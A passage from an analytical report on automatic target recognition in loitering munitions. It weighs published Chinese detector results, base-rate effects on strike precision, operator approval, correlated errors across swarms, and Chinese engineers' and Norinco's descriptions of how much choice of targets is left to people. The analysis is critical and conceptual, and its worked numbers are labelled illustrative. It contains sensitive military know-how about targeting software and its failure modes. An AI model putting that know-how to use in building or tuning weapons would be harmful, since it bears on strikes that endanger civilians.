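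The number of ships is also uncertain, and the 200 images with vessels may show only a few ships, many times each. The camera takes a picture every 0.45 seconds, and a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour moves 25 metres in that time. Each picture covers much more ground than that, so the same ship would appear in many consecutive pictures. At the camera's rate, the 3,850 images amount to about 29 minutes of flying, and the 200 with vessels to 90 seconds.

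The reported speed is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. Liu and colleagues report that the small onboard processor takes 0.359 seconds to process a complete image, or about 920 tiles a second. In the comparison tests, apparently run on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, the same network processed 86.6 tile-sized images a second. The onboard software processes tiles in parallel batches, which may account for part of the difference, but a tenfold advantage for the weaker machine needs an explanation.

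Even with these gaps, the flight is better evidence than another score on stored pictures, because the recognition program ran on a drone and processed new images without help from a computer on the ground. However, it was a surveillance flight, and the software only reported positions. Liu and colleagues say that two images a second may be too slow for tracking. A munition diving at the CH-901's speed of 80 metres a second would travel 40 metres between images. Its camera would produce much smaller images, which a similar processor could search faster, but the software would also have to keep track of one object while the view changed.

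### Weather, clutter and camouflage

The sea is also an easier background than land. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, aircraft appear mostly against a relatively simple sky, and ships against a complex and changing sea. Ground targets have the most difficult setting, with vegetation, buildings, roads and shadows, and they are often camouflaged or partly hidden. The ship detectors in the same review score up to 98.6%, compared with 65.3% for the best VisDrone entry, although the tests differ in more than background.

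Wang and colleagues show a few pictures of bad conditions. In a dark scene with five tanks, their detector finds four. In heavy smoke, it finds one of two and raises no false alarms. Three standard YOLO detectors do worse on the dark scene, and two of them raise false alarms in the smoke. The researchers chose these individual pictures, which show that the detectors can miss tanks in bad conditions but not how often they do. Wang and colleagues also write that rain, fog or snow can reduce accuracy by 35 to 60% and camouflage by up to 40%, but they cite no source for those numbers and don't test them in their own experiments.

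Light can cause false alarms as well as misses. Liu and colleagues found that strong sun glint on the water sometimes made their software report ships that were not there. The software also missed or merged very small vessels that were close together. The researchers had only daytime pictures and have not tested the software in fog, rain or darkness.

*Real-time Detection of Low-altitude Camouflaged Targets Based on Polarization Encoded Images* (2024) describes a detector that uses polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Ordinary cameras don't record it, and it differs between materials that may have the same colour. On a purpose-made dataset with ten classes of camouflaged target, the detector reached an mAP50 of 91.5%. It scored 52.0% on the stricter measure, so it usually found roughly the right place but often drew a loose box. The polarization signal changes with the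 viewing angle and the target's material, which is a problem for a circling aircraft.

The published scores are less informative about decoys. A test can measure whether a detector distinguishes dummy tanks from real ones only if the two are labelled differently, and neither Lü and Wang nor Wang and colleagues describe a class for dummies. If their images included a dummy labelled "tank", reporting it as a tank would have raised the detector's score.

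Chinese reviewers describe these problems as unsolved. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), of the Academy of Military Sciences, a Chinese military research body in Beijing, survey the field in *A Review of UAV Vision Technologies for Intelligent Combat Scenarios*. They credit neural networks with large gains over earlier methods but describe visual detection for drone combat as being at a stage of "preliminary exploration". The difficulties they list include smoke, sudden changes of light, objects of similar shape and motion blur. Huang and colleagues (2025) still see numerous challenges in complex battlefield environments. Both reviews cover published work, and the armed forces may have unpublished results that are better or worse.

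### Terrain, sides and surrender

To test a detector properly on unfamiliar terrain, researchers would train it in one region and season and then try it in another without retraining. Wang and colleagues report runs on VisDrone and on BDD100K, a large set of pictures taken from cars, under the heading "generalization experiments". But a network that can only output "tank" and "soldier" cannot label a van, so they must have retrained it for each set. The runs show that the same design can learn other kinds of object, but not how the detector trained on Ukrainian footage and simulations would perform on a wooded coast or in a snow-covered town.

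The shortage of images makes this hard to fix. According to Miao and colleagues, researchers have very few aerial pictures of real battlefields, and most of the available image sets show their subjects from a level viewpoint instead of from above. Simulated pictures, like those in Wang and colleagues' collection, can fill some of the gap, but only a test on real terrain could establish how well they substitute for real ones.

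More pictures of the same kind would not help a detector learn to tell friend from foe, because the label "tank" covers both armies' vehicles. More specific labels could help when the two armies use different equipment, since a tank's model would then be good evidence of its side. The test with parked aircraft similarly relied on the difference in shape between fighters and airliners. When both sides use the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Soviet-designed T-72, or one side has captured the other's vehicles, a vehicle's shape is not enough to identify its side.

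Civilian use of trucks poses a similar difficulty. Feng and colleagues' detector scored 99.5% on trucks, but it could not distinguish a truck carrying shells from one carrying flour. Huang and colleagues list surroundings, such as roads and military positions, among the clues that can help software recognise a ground target. A truck beside a gun position is more likely to be military than one at a market, but a farmer's truck driving past the position would look as suspicious as one supplying it.

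A detector can score higher by reporting soldiers whom it is unlawful to attack. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of action, but Wang and colleagues' collection has one class for soldiers, with no separate label for either condition. If a picture shows a soldier with raised hands and an annotator has boxed the figure as "soldier", a detector that leaves the figure out has lower recall than one that reports it.

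## What an accuracy figure says about a strike

A maker that calls its target recognition "90 percent accurate" may mean that the software finds 90% of the targets, that 90% of the vehicles it reports as targets are targets, or that it labels 90% of all vehicles correctly. Only the second figure gives the chance that a reported vehicle is a target, and it holds only where the mix of vehicles matches the mix in the test. A maker cannot know in advance what share of the vehicles on a real road will be targets.

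### One hundred vehicles

Suppose a loitering munition searches a road that carries 100 vehicles in an afternoon, 5 of them military targets and 95 civilian. Its software has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These numbers, and those in all the worked examples that follow, are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

On average, the software reports 4.5 of the 5 targets and mistakenly reports 4.75 of the 95 civilian vehicles as targets. So 4.5 of its 9.25 reports are correct, a precision of about 49%. If the vehicles appear in random order and the weapon attacks the first one reported, it is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a target.

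On a road near the front, where 50 of the 100 vehicles are targets, the same weapon with the same software would correctly report 45 targets and mistake an average of 2.5 civilian vehicles for targets. Its precision would be about 95%.

If *p* is the share of vehicles that are targets, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this formula to people whom a surveillance system flags as suspects. It describes a "base-rate trap", in which people judge a report only by the quality of the detector and ignore the base rate, *p*.

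Each report multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a target by *r*/*f*, here 18. The odds rise from 1:19 to 18:19 on the civilian road and from 1:1 to 18:1 on the front-line road. For nine in ten reports to be right, a third of the vehicles would have to be targets.

If the road carries no targets, every target the software reports is a mistake. Assuming that its mistakes are independent, the chance that it has reported at least one civilian vehicle as a target is above half after 14 of them. A munition that finds nothing at first keeps circling, and each further civilian vehicle it sees is another chance for a mistake.

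The share of all vehicles labelled correctly can be badly misleading here. It is higher on the civilian road (about 95%) than on the front-line road (92.5%), even though the reports are worse on the civilian road. Software that never reported anything would also score 95% there. Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that an object detector has no clear count of correctly ignored objects, because most of an image is background. "Accuracy" for detectors can therefore mean correct detections divided by the sum of correct, false and missed ones. By that definition, the recognition software is 46% accurate on the civilian road. Yu warns more generally against treating a recognition score as a simple statistic of the data, since it describes how a whole system performs a task.

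The same caution applies to published precision. Wang and colleagues' 86.1% comes from a collection of tank and soldier pictures. Precision would be lower on a road full of delivery vans, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

### Where the weapon flies

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, draws a legal conclusion from this dependence on place. It argues that when armies target each other's equipment, distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets largely means recognising objects such as tanks. An anti-tank weapon may well attack heavy construction vehicles if it searches an area that contains them. That would count against using it there, but the attack might still be lawful if destroying the tanks was important enough and no more discriminating weapon was available.

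The two roads support part of this argument, since the same weapon can be right 95% of the time in one place and 49% in another. The International Committee of the Red Cross writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armies have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. In those places *p* is close to 1, and even a mediocre detector is usually right. The organisation is worried about a recent loosening of limits on where armies use these weapons and against what, which lowers *p*.

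*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also holds that the mistakes of a reliable system are fairly predictable. Predicting them requires knowing *p* and *f* for the road in question. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that a loitering munition may strike hours or days after activation, possibly miles away. By then, the army may have left the road and farmers may be using it again.

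The false-alarm rate can change too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that targeting software can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. If *f* rises from 5% to 10% on the civilian road, precision drops from 49% to 32%. Yu distinguishes closed environments, with a fixed list of targets and a known background, from open ones, where both can change. War is an open environment, so a false-alarm rate measured on a closed test set may not hold there.

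The chance that the target is lawful can be lower than the precision, because a correctly identified tank may belong to the weapon's own side or have a crew that is surrendering.

### Adding a person who can refuse

An operator who approves or rejects each proposal can remove some of the mistakes. Suppose the operator on the civilian road rejects 70% of the false proposals and mistakenly rejects 5% of the true ones. That leaves 4.275 of the 4.5 true proposals and 1.425 of the 4.75 false ones, which raises precision from 49% to 75%.

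This is a large improvement, but one strike in four still hits a civilian vehicle. To bring precision to 90%, the operator would have to reject nine in ten of the false proposals. If the operator rejected only one in ten, precision would be 50%, almost the same as with no approval step.

Operator approval is appealing because a protected object loses its protection only if the operator and the machine both misjudge it. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the combinations in an appendix table, which also shows that either of them can mistakenly prevent an attack on a real target. In the example, the share of targets attacked falls from 90% to 85.5%.

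However, the operator's 70% has to apply to the vehicles the software mistakes for targets, which are not typical civilian vehicles. An operator might dismiss a red hatchback every time, but the software would rarely flag one. It is more likely to flag an excavator under a tarpaulin, seen through haze, which may also look like a tank to the operator. Multiplying the software's usual error rate by a person's usual error rate therefore makes the pair look safer than it is. Experiments are needed to measure how many of the software's mistakes people catch.

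Whether 75% is enough depends partly on the country. Sari compares the levels of certainty that national manuals require before an attack. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, so 75% is enough and 49% falls just short. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty" but don't give a number. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would do. An operator may also have information the software lacks, such as a scout's report about a particular vehicle, which can push the probability for that target well above or below the average for all proposals.

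### When a person marks the object

Under object designation, a person has picked a target, so the software does not have to find the 5 targets among 100 vehicles. Its main error is following the wrong object.

Suppose 95 of every 100 vehicles that operators mark are targets. The tracker stays on the marked vehicle 90 times in 100 and otherwise switches to another vehicle at random. About 86% of strikes then hit a target on the civilian road, and just over 90% on the front-line road. The mix of traffic matters much less than it does when the software searches alone, because it affects only the strikes in which the tracker switches. The mix would matter more if operators also made more mistakes where targets are rare, which is plausible.

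Tracking researchers call a nearby object that resembles the target a distractor. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, describe distractors as a substantial source of failure, especially when the target leaves the picture and comes back. The tracker may then follow the distractor and never return to the target. They also found that many standard test videos are too easy for modern trackers, so good results on them hide failures on the hard ones. From 808 videos, they selected 180 in which distractors are present in at least a third of the frames.

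SAM2, a general-purpose video model, produces three candidate outlines of the target in each frame and keeps the one it scores highest. Videnović and her co-authors found that shortly before SAM2 lost the target, one of the rejected outlines often already covered the distractor. They used this disagreement between outlines as a signal to store the frame for later comparison, which made the tracker less likely to drift.

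The problem remains for small aircraft. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), a paper on drones that track other drones, reports that similar objects still occasionally lead to "incorrect but visually plausible localization". An operator would see a steady box around something that looks like the target.

### Ten munitions and one mistake

Several detectors in a swarm may be safer or less safe than one. Suppose ten munitions scan the same civilian truck, and each has a 5% chance of misidentifying it as a target. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one misidentifies the truck and about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten do.

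If all ten munitions run the same software and make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one is wrong about this truck stays at 5%, but when one is wrong, all ten are. The average is half a wrong report per truck in both cases. Independent mistakes usually occur one at a time, so the other nine reports contradict the wrong one, whereas a shared mistake leaves no correct report to contradict it.

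Real munitions would fall in between, because they see the truck from different angles. If the software misidentifies 4% of civilian trucks from every angle and its remaining errors depend on the angle, the chance that at least one of the ten munitions errs is about 13%, and the chance that all ten err is still 4%.

This is why agreement among identical detectors is weak confirmation. On the civilian road, a vehicle reported once has a 49% chance of being a target. A second report from an independent detector would raise that to about 94%, but one from the same software, making the same errors, would leave it at 49%. In the mixed example, where the munitions share most of their false alarms, the probability rises only to between 52% and 54%.

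A swarm could require several members to agree before it attacks, or let any one of them trigger the attack. This choice matters a great deal when the detectors err independently, but makes no difference when they all make the same mistake. Nagao and Machida state the general rule that no voting scheme can correct an error common to all the detectors.

In a driving simulator, a single small YOLO detector's errors, counting misses and false detections together, averaged 19.4% of the objects in each image. Errors it shared with a YOLO model of a different generation made up 14.5% to 15.6%, while those it shared with FCOS, which has a different design, made up 7.8%. Several of the Chinese groups that publish recognition tests start from YOLO, so even munitions from different makers might share more mistakes than their number suggests.

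The errors common to all views also fell, to 9.7%, when Nagao and Machida gave one YOLO detector pictures from five cameras mounted side by side. That is the best result a perfect voting scheme could achieve. But with the simple schemes they tried, the five-camera system scored a lower mAP than the centre camera alone, partly because the outer cameras had a poorer view of the objects counted in the test. Munitions approaching from opposite sides would have more varied views than cameras 30 centimetres apart, but the simulator test does not measure how much this would help.

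Insurers are also interested in losses that occur together. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, trained several kinds of image classifier on the same pictures in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). The errors of two similar convolutional networks, the type most used for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of model.

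If the errors of *N* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges count as roughly *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model answering forecasting questions, so ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that this effective number has a ceiling, however many judges are added, as long as the correlation stays positive. At 0.68, even a thousand copies would count as fewer than 1.5. The figure does not carry over to munitions, because forecasting differs from spotting tanks, but *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. Seventeen of those models counted as fewer than three independent voters.

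### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to decide how high an object's confidence score must be before the weapon treats it as a target. On the civilian road, the choice might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Targets reported, of 5 | Civilian vehicles reported, of 95 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 15% | 4.8 | 14.25 | 25% |
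| 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 1% | 3.5 | 0.95 | 79% |

The best row depends partly on how a commander weighs hitting a civilian vehicle against letting a target escape. A commander who considers the first nine times as bad as the second should want the weapon to attack only when the probability of a target is above 90%. It is difficult to turn that judgement into a threshold, because the probability that a vehicle with a given score is a target changes with the traffic.

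Under class assignment, people make this choice before the weapon has found anything. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and the threshold is one of those conditions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) similarly describes "last mile" weapons as making the final selection within narrow parameters that people have already set, so the remaining worries are mostly about reliability and mistakes.

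Setting the threshold can affect which vehicle the weapon hits, but it leaves the choice of vehicle to the weapon. If a tractor with a score of 0.62 comes down the road ahead of a tank with a score of 0.87, a weapon with a threshold of 0.5 attacks the tractor, while one with a threshold of 0.8 passes over it and attacks the tank. The person who set the threshold decided how much risk of error to accept but, like a programmer who writes a ranking rule, knew nothing about these two vehicles. Setting the threshold is still a human decision, and someone can be held responsible for it. Sari classes such settings as second-order acts, choices about how selection will later work.

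Sari adds that if a weapon adjusted its own threshold as it learned, it would no longer be merely applying a human decision about how much certainty is acceptable.

### If the machine chooses better

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer the software. Suppose a tired operator with a few seconds per vehicle finds 80% of the targets and mistakes 10% of the civilian vehicles for targets. On the civilian road, they would pick out 4 targets and 9.5 civilian vehicles, a precision of about 30%. The software's 49% is poor, but it would wrongly pick out almost five fewer civilian vehicles and find slightly more targets. Anyone who still insisted on a human choosing would have to justify the added danger to the people in those vehicles.

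*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes this comparison in legal terms. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a helicopter crew need not notice what an infantryman in the trench can see. On this view, an autonomous weapon would meet the main requirement for distinguishing combatants from civilians if it recognised uniforms about as well as a soldier in a similar position.

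The comparison is fair only if the software and the operator face the same traffic and each has the information it would have in practice. There are also more than two options. The software with an operator who rejects 70% of its false proposals would hit fewer civilian vehicles than either alone. The software with a threshold of 0.8 and no operator would hit fewer still, but it would also miss more targets. Other numbers would reverse that order, so only measurements under realistic conditions could show which arrangement does the least harm.

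Higher accuracy would not make the software's choice of target a human one, just as an operator who mistakes a tractor for a tank and marks it has still selected the tractor.

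## How Chinese weapon engineers describe the operator's role

Engineers at a Chinese state-owned defence company argue for letting a weapon choose its own target on the grounds that operators cannot keep up with a swarm. Another argument is that software might make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier.

*Development Status and Key Technology Analysis of Loitering Munition* is an October 2025 review by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues at the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) in Nanjing. Zhang specialises in command systems, and two of the three co-authors specialise in unmanned equipment. They list five technical bottlenecks: propulsion, jamming, a lack of common standards, cost and insufficient machine intelligence. They write that software has become much better at recognising targets, but its ability to make decisions by itself in complex surroundings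 is still limited. In most cases, they add, an operator has to step in, which restricts large-scale swarm use and wastes the advantage of numbers.

### One review, three jobs for the operator

Zhang and colleagues do not explain what stepping in (介入) involves. The term could mean marking a truck, approving a truck that the software has boxed, or breaking off an attack that looks wrong, and only marking the truck would clearly count as selecting it.

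In a passage on control systems, Zhang and colleagues write that flying an ordinary drone already takes skill, because the pilot has to keep the aircraft steady, plan its route and interpret its pictures. With a loitering munition, the same person must also search for a target, recognise it, lock on and attack. They want software to take over more of the flying so that operators can spend most of their time and attention on finding and recognising targets. They add that operators should be able to intervene simply, safely and reliably.

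In the earlier example of three similar trucks on a road, this operator could compare the picture with the scout's report and mark the middle truck. This is still object designation, because the operator chooses the target. The choice is probably more careful, since the software does the flying and the operator has more time to look.

The operator has almost no role in Zhang and colleagues' section on future trends. Their ideal munition would autonomously search for targets, sort friend from foe in real time and attack several targets. The swarm would rank targets by priority, divide the tasks over a network without a central node and depend less on a ground station. On the same road, it would find three trucks, rank them and send munitions at them, so the operator's role would be class assignment at most. With two munitions for three trucks, the ranking rule would determine which truck is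 not attacked. The friend-or-foe sorting also has no obvious category for a civilian bus.

The engineers therefore want to automate flight so that people can search for and recognise targets, but they also want to automate searching and recognising. These aims may belong to different periods, because the review lists help for the operator among current key technologies and autonomous search among later developments. Help with flying also suits a soldier with a single munition. Autonomous search is more suited to a swarm, because better flight control would reduce the work each munition requires, but someone would still have to look at every target. Zhang and colleagues do not make either distinction themselves.

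Their history of the weapon shows that technical progress does not always reduce human control. They divide loitering munitions into three generations. Early ones such as the Harpy sent back no live pictures and could not change targets. The Harpy used 1980s electronics to select which radar to attack. Between 2000 and 2015, better radio links, with a delay of less than 1.5 seconds, let a person control the attack and switch targets on weapons such as the American Switchblade. Since 2015, weapons such as Russia's KUB-BLA and Turkey's Kargu have carried artificial intelligence chips.

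Even a short delay can matter under human control. A truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres in 1.5 seconds. Suppose three trucks are driving in a line, 20 metres apart, and the operator marks the middle one. If the software does not correct for a 1.5-second delay, the mark lands 15 metres behind the middle truck and 5 metres ahead of the rear one.

Zhang and colleagues also write that the newest generation has cut decision time from minutes to milliseconds and can recognise a target, assess the threat and decide to attack in an instant. Shortly afterwards they write that operators usually have to step in, which is difficult to reconcile with the first claim. Both could be true if a chip can compute an answer in milliseconds but armies do not yet trust it enough to act on it.

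### Three stages of terminal guidance

Military engineers had described a similar path two years earlier in *Research and prospect of intelligent technology of optoelectronic imaging terminal guidance* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a review of the cameras and software that steer missiles and bombs in the final phase of flight. Lead author Yu Junting and two co-authors belong to People's Liberation Army units 93184 and 93129 in Beijing. The fourth author, Li, works at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

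They write that guidance against ships and ground targets generally combines a human in the loop with automatic image processing to acquire and track the target. Against aircraft and missiles, the software does this alone. They consider the sky a simpler background than land or sea, but targets in the air move faster and require quicker processing. People are therefore involved where software has the most trouble with the background and where there is usually more time to act.

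Yu Junting and colleagues list civilian vehicles alongside trees, smoke, camouflage and decoys as problems for recognition and tracking in ground attacks. An engineer can treat a bus as clutter that might confuse the tracker, but the people planning the attack must also avoid hitting it. Better recognition would help with both problems, but only where the software can distinguish civilian vehicles from targets.

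The review does not specify which steps the person performs. As the weapon approaches, the software compares the image with its information about the target and returns to searching if the match becomes too weak. The engineers' diagram shows no operator at this step, called re-acquisition.

Yu Junting and colleagues divide future development into three stages. They do not mention an operator in any stage, so the last column of this table is an inference.

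| Stage | What the weapon should be able to do | What a person might still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Recognise targets, navigate, resist jamming and make some decisions, with part of the ability of human vision | Which object to attack, by designation or approval |
| Single weapon | Find, recognise and attack targets by itself, as an independent member of a force | The area and type of target |
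| Group of weapons | Understand the purpose of an operation and divide the tasks among the group | The purpose of the operation |

Once a weapon can find and attack targets by itself, the weapon rather than the operator selects the target. If a group of weapons can infer targets from the purpose of an operation, a person might not even specify a type of target. Given an order to stop supplies reaching the front, for example, the weapons would have to identify trucks as targets and then choose which ones to hit.

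The engineers treat choosing the target as a technical problem. A missile that looks for its target only after launch may well find several, and they say an important challenge is making it pick out and attack the one of high value or high threat. They also want groups of weapons to plan for the greatest effect and to learn from results during the battle. If that learning changed how a weapon ranks targets, it would create the same difficulty that Sari sees in weapons that adjust their own thresholds.

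In a 2023 review, Yu Junting and colleagues wrote that neither China nor any other country had yet produced a fully intelligent guided weapon. Yu, Li and Xie (2025), in *Review of intelligent technology in infrared imaging tracking systems*, divided the path to such a weapon into five stages and placed the field in the third, where the software still performs single functions. But Yu Junting and colleagues also wrote in the 2023 review that the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile navigates and attacks entirely by itself and rejects false targets among many ships. The five stages seem to measure how closely the processing resembles human thought. A weapon at a low stage can still choose what it hits, as the Harpy does.

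### Where recognition specialists place people

In a 2022 review of ATR, the radar specialist Yu Wenxian gives people a larger role. Yu counts human-machine collaboration among the core technologies because people can label data, check results and contribute their own judgement. The examples come mainly from work at sea. In one line of research on recognising underwater objects, engineers made the operator part of the recognition system. In another, they ran real trials to compare several ways of dividing the work between people and machines.

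Yu Wenxian regards uncertainty as inherent in ATR. Targets hide and deceive, conditions change, and a sensor may observe an object only briefly. Combining information from several sources reduces the uncertainty. Neural networks add another risk because it is hard to explain their output to the people who use it to make decisions. This is a reason to keep an operator, but it also weakens the operator's check, because the person approving an attack has little besides the picture to go on if the software cannot show why it marked a truck.

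Yu treats the human role as a requirement to settle for each task, along with the number of targets, the time available and the accuracy needed. The same recognition software could therefore support object designation on one mission and class assignment on another. Yu warns that such requirements are mostly qualitative, that the imagined mission may differ greatly from the real one, and that many recognition researchers find it hard to take part in overall system design. These researchers know best when the software fails, but they may have little influence over whether anyone checks its results.

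Yu Wenxian recommends defining a set of possible targets for each kind of mission and quickly training the software to recognize them. Narrowing the range of situations should make recognition more reliable. The people involved would still be choosing classes of targets.

Miao and colleagues, at the Academy of Military Sciences, pay less attention to the operator. Early in their 2024 review, they write that drones can identify tanks and missile launchers with very high accuracy, track partly hidden targets, guide weapons to them and in some cases even make decisions autonomously. Later they list hidden targets among the unsolved problems and say current systems are not accurate, fast or adaptable enough to be as reliable as missions require, so the early passage is better read as describing what drones are supposed to do.

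In that review, Miao and colleagues describe people mainly as commanders who receive pictures and predictions to support their decisions. They praise neural networks for reducing human intervention, but by this they mean the work of engineers who used to design visual features by hand, not soldiers' selection of targets.

Huang and colleagues mention a final human check only as a feature of foreign systems. In a table comparing Chinese work with foreign work, represented by the United States, they write that foreign developers feed recognition results into command systems and emphasise having a person who can intervene and who gives final confirmation. For China, they emphasise complete drone packages and quick engineering, and cite power-line inspection as a successful civilian use. The table lists characteristic strengths, so the lack of a human check in the Chinese column is weak evidence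 that Chinese weapons lack one. Final confirmation would in any case be a form of approval.

### Foreign examples and borrowed figures

Chinese weapons are largely missing from the guidance reviews. Yu, Li and Xie list 24 missiles and bombs from the United States, Europe, Israel and Russia and rate the intelligence of nearly all of them. Only three are rated "strong", and none of those has been in combat, according to the same table. The stated purpose is to draw lessons for China's own development. Writing about American missiles also lets military engineers discuss the capabilities they want without revealing China's existing ones. When the 2023 review mentions a human in the loop, it is therefore describing foreign practice.

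Zhang and colleagues write that the Chinese army has the CH-901 and FH-901 in service, and that two other Chinese product families can carry out "highly intelligent" saturation attacks. They do not explain how an operator of any of these weapons chooses a target, or reconcile the "highly intelligent" attacks with the insufficient intelligence they describe later.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' figures also differ widely from those in other sources. They price the Switchblade 300 at $6,000, while Bode and Watts put it at about $50,000. They give the Harpy an endurance of two hours, while its maker advertises nine. Different versions of the weapons may explain part of these differences, but Zhang and colleagues do not give a source for their table. Their remark about operators depends less on such data, though they offer no measurements for it either.

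Engineers who write reviews also have a reason to stress both the present weaknesses and the value of overcoming them, because each bottleneck they list is a project that someone could fund. The statement that operators usually have to step in still deserves more weight than the forecasts, because it concerns current practice and goes against the more confident claims in the same review. Other reviewers' admissions support it, but they are not fully independent confirmation, since the reviewers draw on much of the same published research and many of the same foreign examples.

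A paper can also give a different impression in Chinese than in English. The English version of Yu Wenxian's review is more openly military than the Chinese. It adds "friend or foe" to the attributes that ATR should establish and "engagement" to the tasks it supports. *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems* (Zou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is less openly military in English, where it calls the swarm a "promising operational paradigm". In Chinese it describes swarms of loitering munitions as a disruptive force that the major military powers are competing to develop.

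### The engineering case for removing the operator

If an operator needs 20 seconds to find, recognise and mark each target, assigning targets to 48 munitions would take 16 minutes. The shortest published flight time for the CH-901 is 40 minutes, so one operator could in principle select a target for every munition.

A single operator is a bottleneck for the saturation attacks Zhang and colleagues want, in which many munitions arrive at once to overwhelm a defence. If each munition attacks as soon as it has a target, the defenders face one every 20 seconds. If they all wait for the last one, the first munition has to follow its truck for about 16 minutes, and it could switch to another vehicle at each tree or bridge along the road.

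Eight operators could mark the 48 targets in two minutes. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this option, which would require more trained people, control stations and radio capacity. But the limit comes from the number of munitions per operator, which an army can lower without letting the software select targets.

Speed is a weaker reason to remove the operator. According to Zhang and colleagues, the newest munitions have shortened the cycle from reconnaissance to damage assessment from more than 45 minutes to less than 3. A person who takes 20 seconds to choose a target uses about a ninth of those 3 minutes, so most of the time saved would remain even if a person marked every target.

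Jamming is a more serious problem, because an operator cannot mark anything once the radio link is lost. In a July 2026 review of perception, planning, decision-making, guidance and communications, Zou and colleagues name poor connectivity and weak onboard computing as conditions that swarms must cope with in combat. The two problems make each other worse, because losing the link leaves recognition to the aircraft's small computer when no person can check it.

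Zhang and colleagues hope a swarm will allow more attacks at once, but they do not argue that it would choose targets more accurately than people would. If precision stays the same, more attacks also mean more mistakes. In the earlier illustrative example of a mainly civilian road, precision was 49% for the software alone and 75% with an operator's approval. At those rates, 48 munitions would hit about 24 civilian vehicles without an operator and 12 with one.

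Zhang and colleagues also want a munition to keep some ability to carry out its task when its sensors fail or an enemy jams its link. If an operator has already marked the middle truck, this could mean completing the dive. If nobody has marked a target, the munition could give up the attack or choose a truck by itself, and the engineers do not specify which.

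## Claims in sales material, patents and tenders

On 21 July 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco staged a mock battle in Inner Mongolia to show its export drones. Fan and Liu (2025) covered it for the Chinese edition of the state-run newspaper *Global Times* and interviewed Ben Chi, a Norinco expert, about several loitering munitions. Ben described the human role very differently from one munition to the next.

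One vehicle can launch 32 Feilong-30 munitions, which use object designation. Their operators search for targets on a television or infrared picture, can change any munition's course, and decide when to attack and what to hit. The Feilong-300A, an anti-radar munition, uses class assignment, as the Harpy does. Before launch, its operators can set it to prioritize a frequency band, such as that of the large radars that protect a whole region, and it attacks an enemy radar once the radar switches on.

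Ben described the Feilong-60A as having an "autonomous closed loop" from reconnaissance to damage assessment, and said it can also scout and strike autonomously. He did not say who selects the target. The omission may be significant, since Ben did describe the operator's job on the Feilong-30. But Ben also said that the Feilong-60A's low speed makes it easier to network and to control as a group, so someone presumably controls it.

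### The Feilong-60A

The Feilong-60A is launched from the SR-5, a truck-mounted launcher that also fires ordinary guided rockets. Each launcher holds up to twelve Feilong-60As. Norinco has finished developing the munition, according to Chen's *China Completes Development Of Rocket-Launched Loitering Munition*.

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Norinco expert Cheng Ziheng said that the company's multiple rocket launcher and loitering munition can together "autonomously achieve" a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting "without additional support" (Global Times, *Combat system 'combining cluster loitering ammunition with multiple rocket launcher' unveiled*, 2024).

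Cheng was talking about a system that includes a launcher and its crew, so the "deciding" that closes the loop could be a soldier choosing the target. The missing "support" may be help from other military units. Ma Jun (2024), reporting from the same show for the Chinese *Global Times*, quotes an unnamed expert who says that military powers use aircraft to find targets for their long-range artillery, while most countries cannot. The Feilong-60A lets a rocket battery do its own scouting, so on that reading "autonomous" means that the artillery doesn't need the air force to find targets.

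The claims went further in 2026, when Norinco showed the munition at the Defence Services Asia exhibition in Malaysia. *Feilong‑60A, China’s rocket‑launched ‘Thinking Swarm’ for deep precision fires* (Roukoz, 2026) cites Chinese media and industry sources that describe a munition that monitors the battlefield after launch, detects and recognises targets, and plans strikes together with the rocket battery. They say it can work without a permanent link to an operator. Onboard software reportedly divides the targets among the munitions according to distance, remaining flight time and which weapon suits which target. A battery could fire a salvo into an area where targets are only suspected, and the munitions would spread out and search.

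Taken literally, this is class assignment, because a person chooses the area and the software chooses the objects. But two of the words are less precise than they seem.

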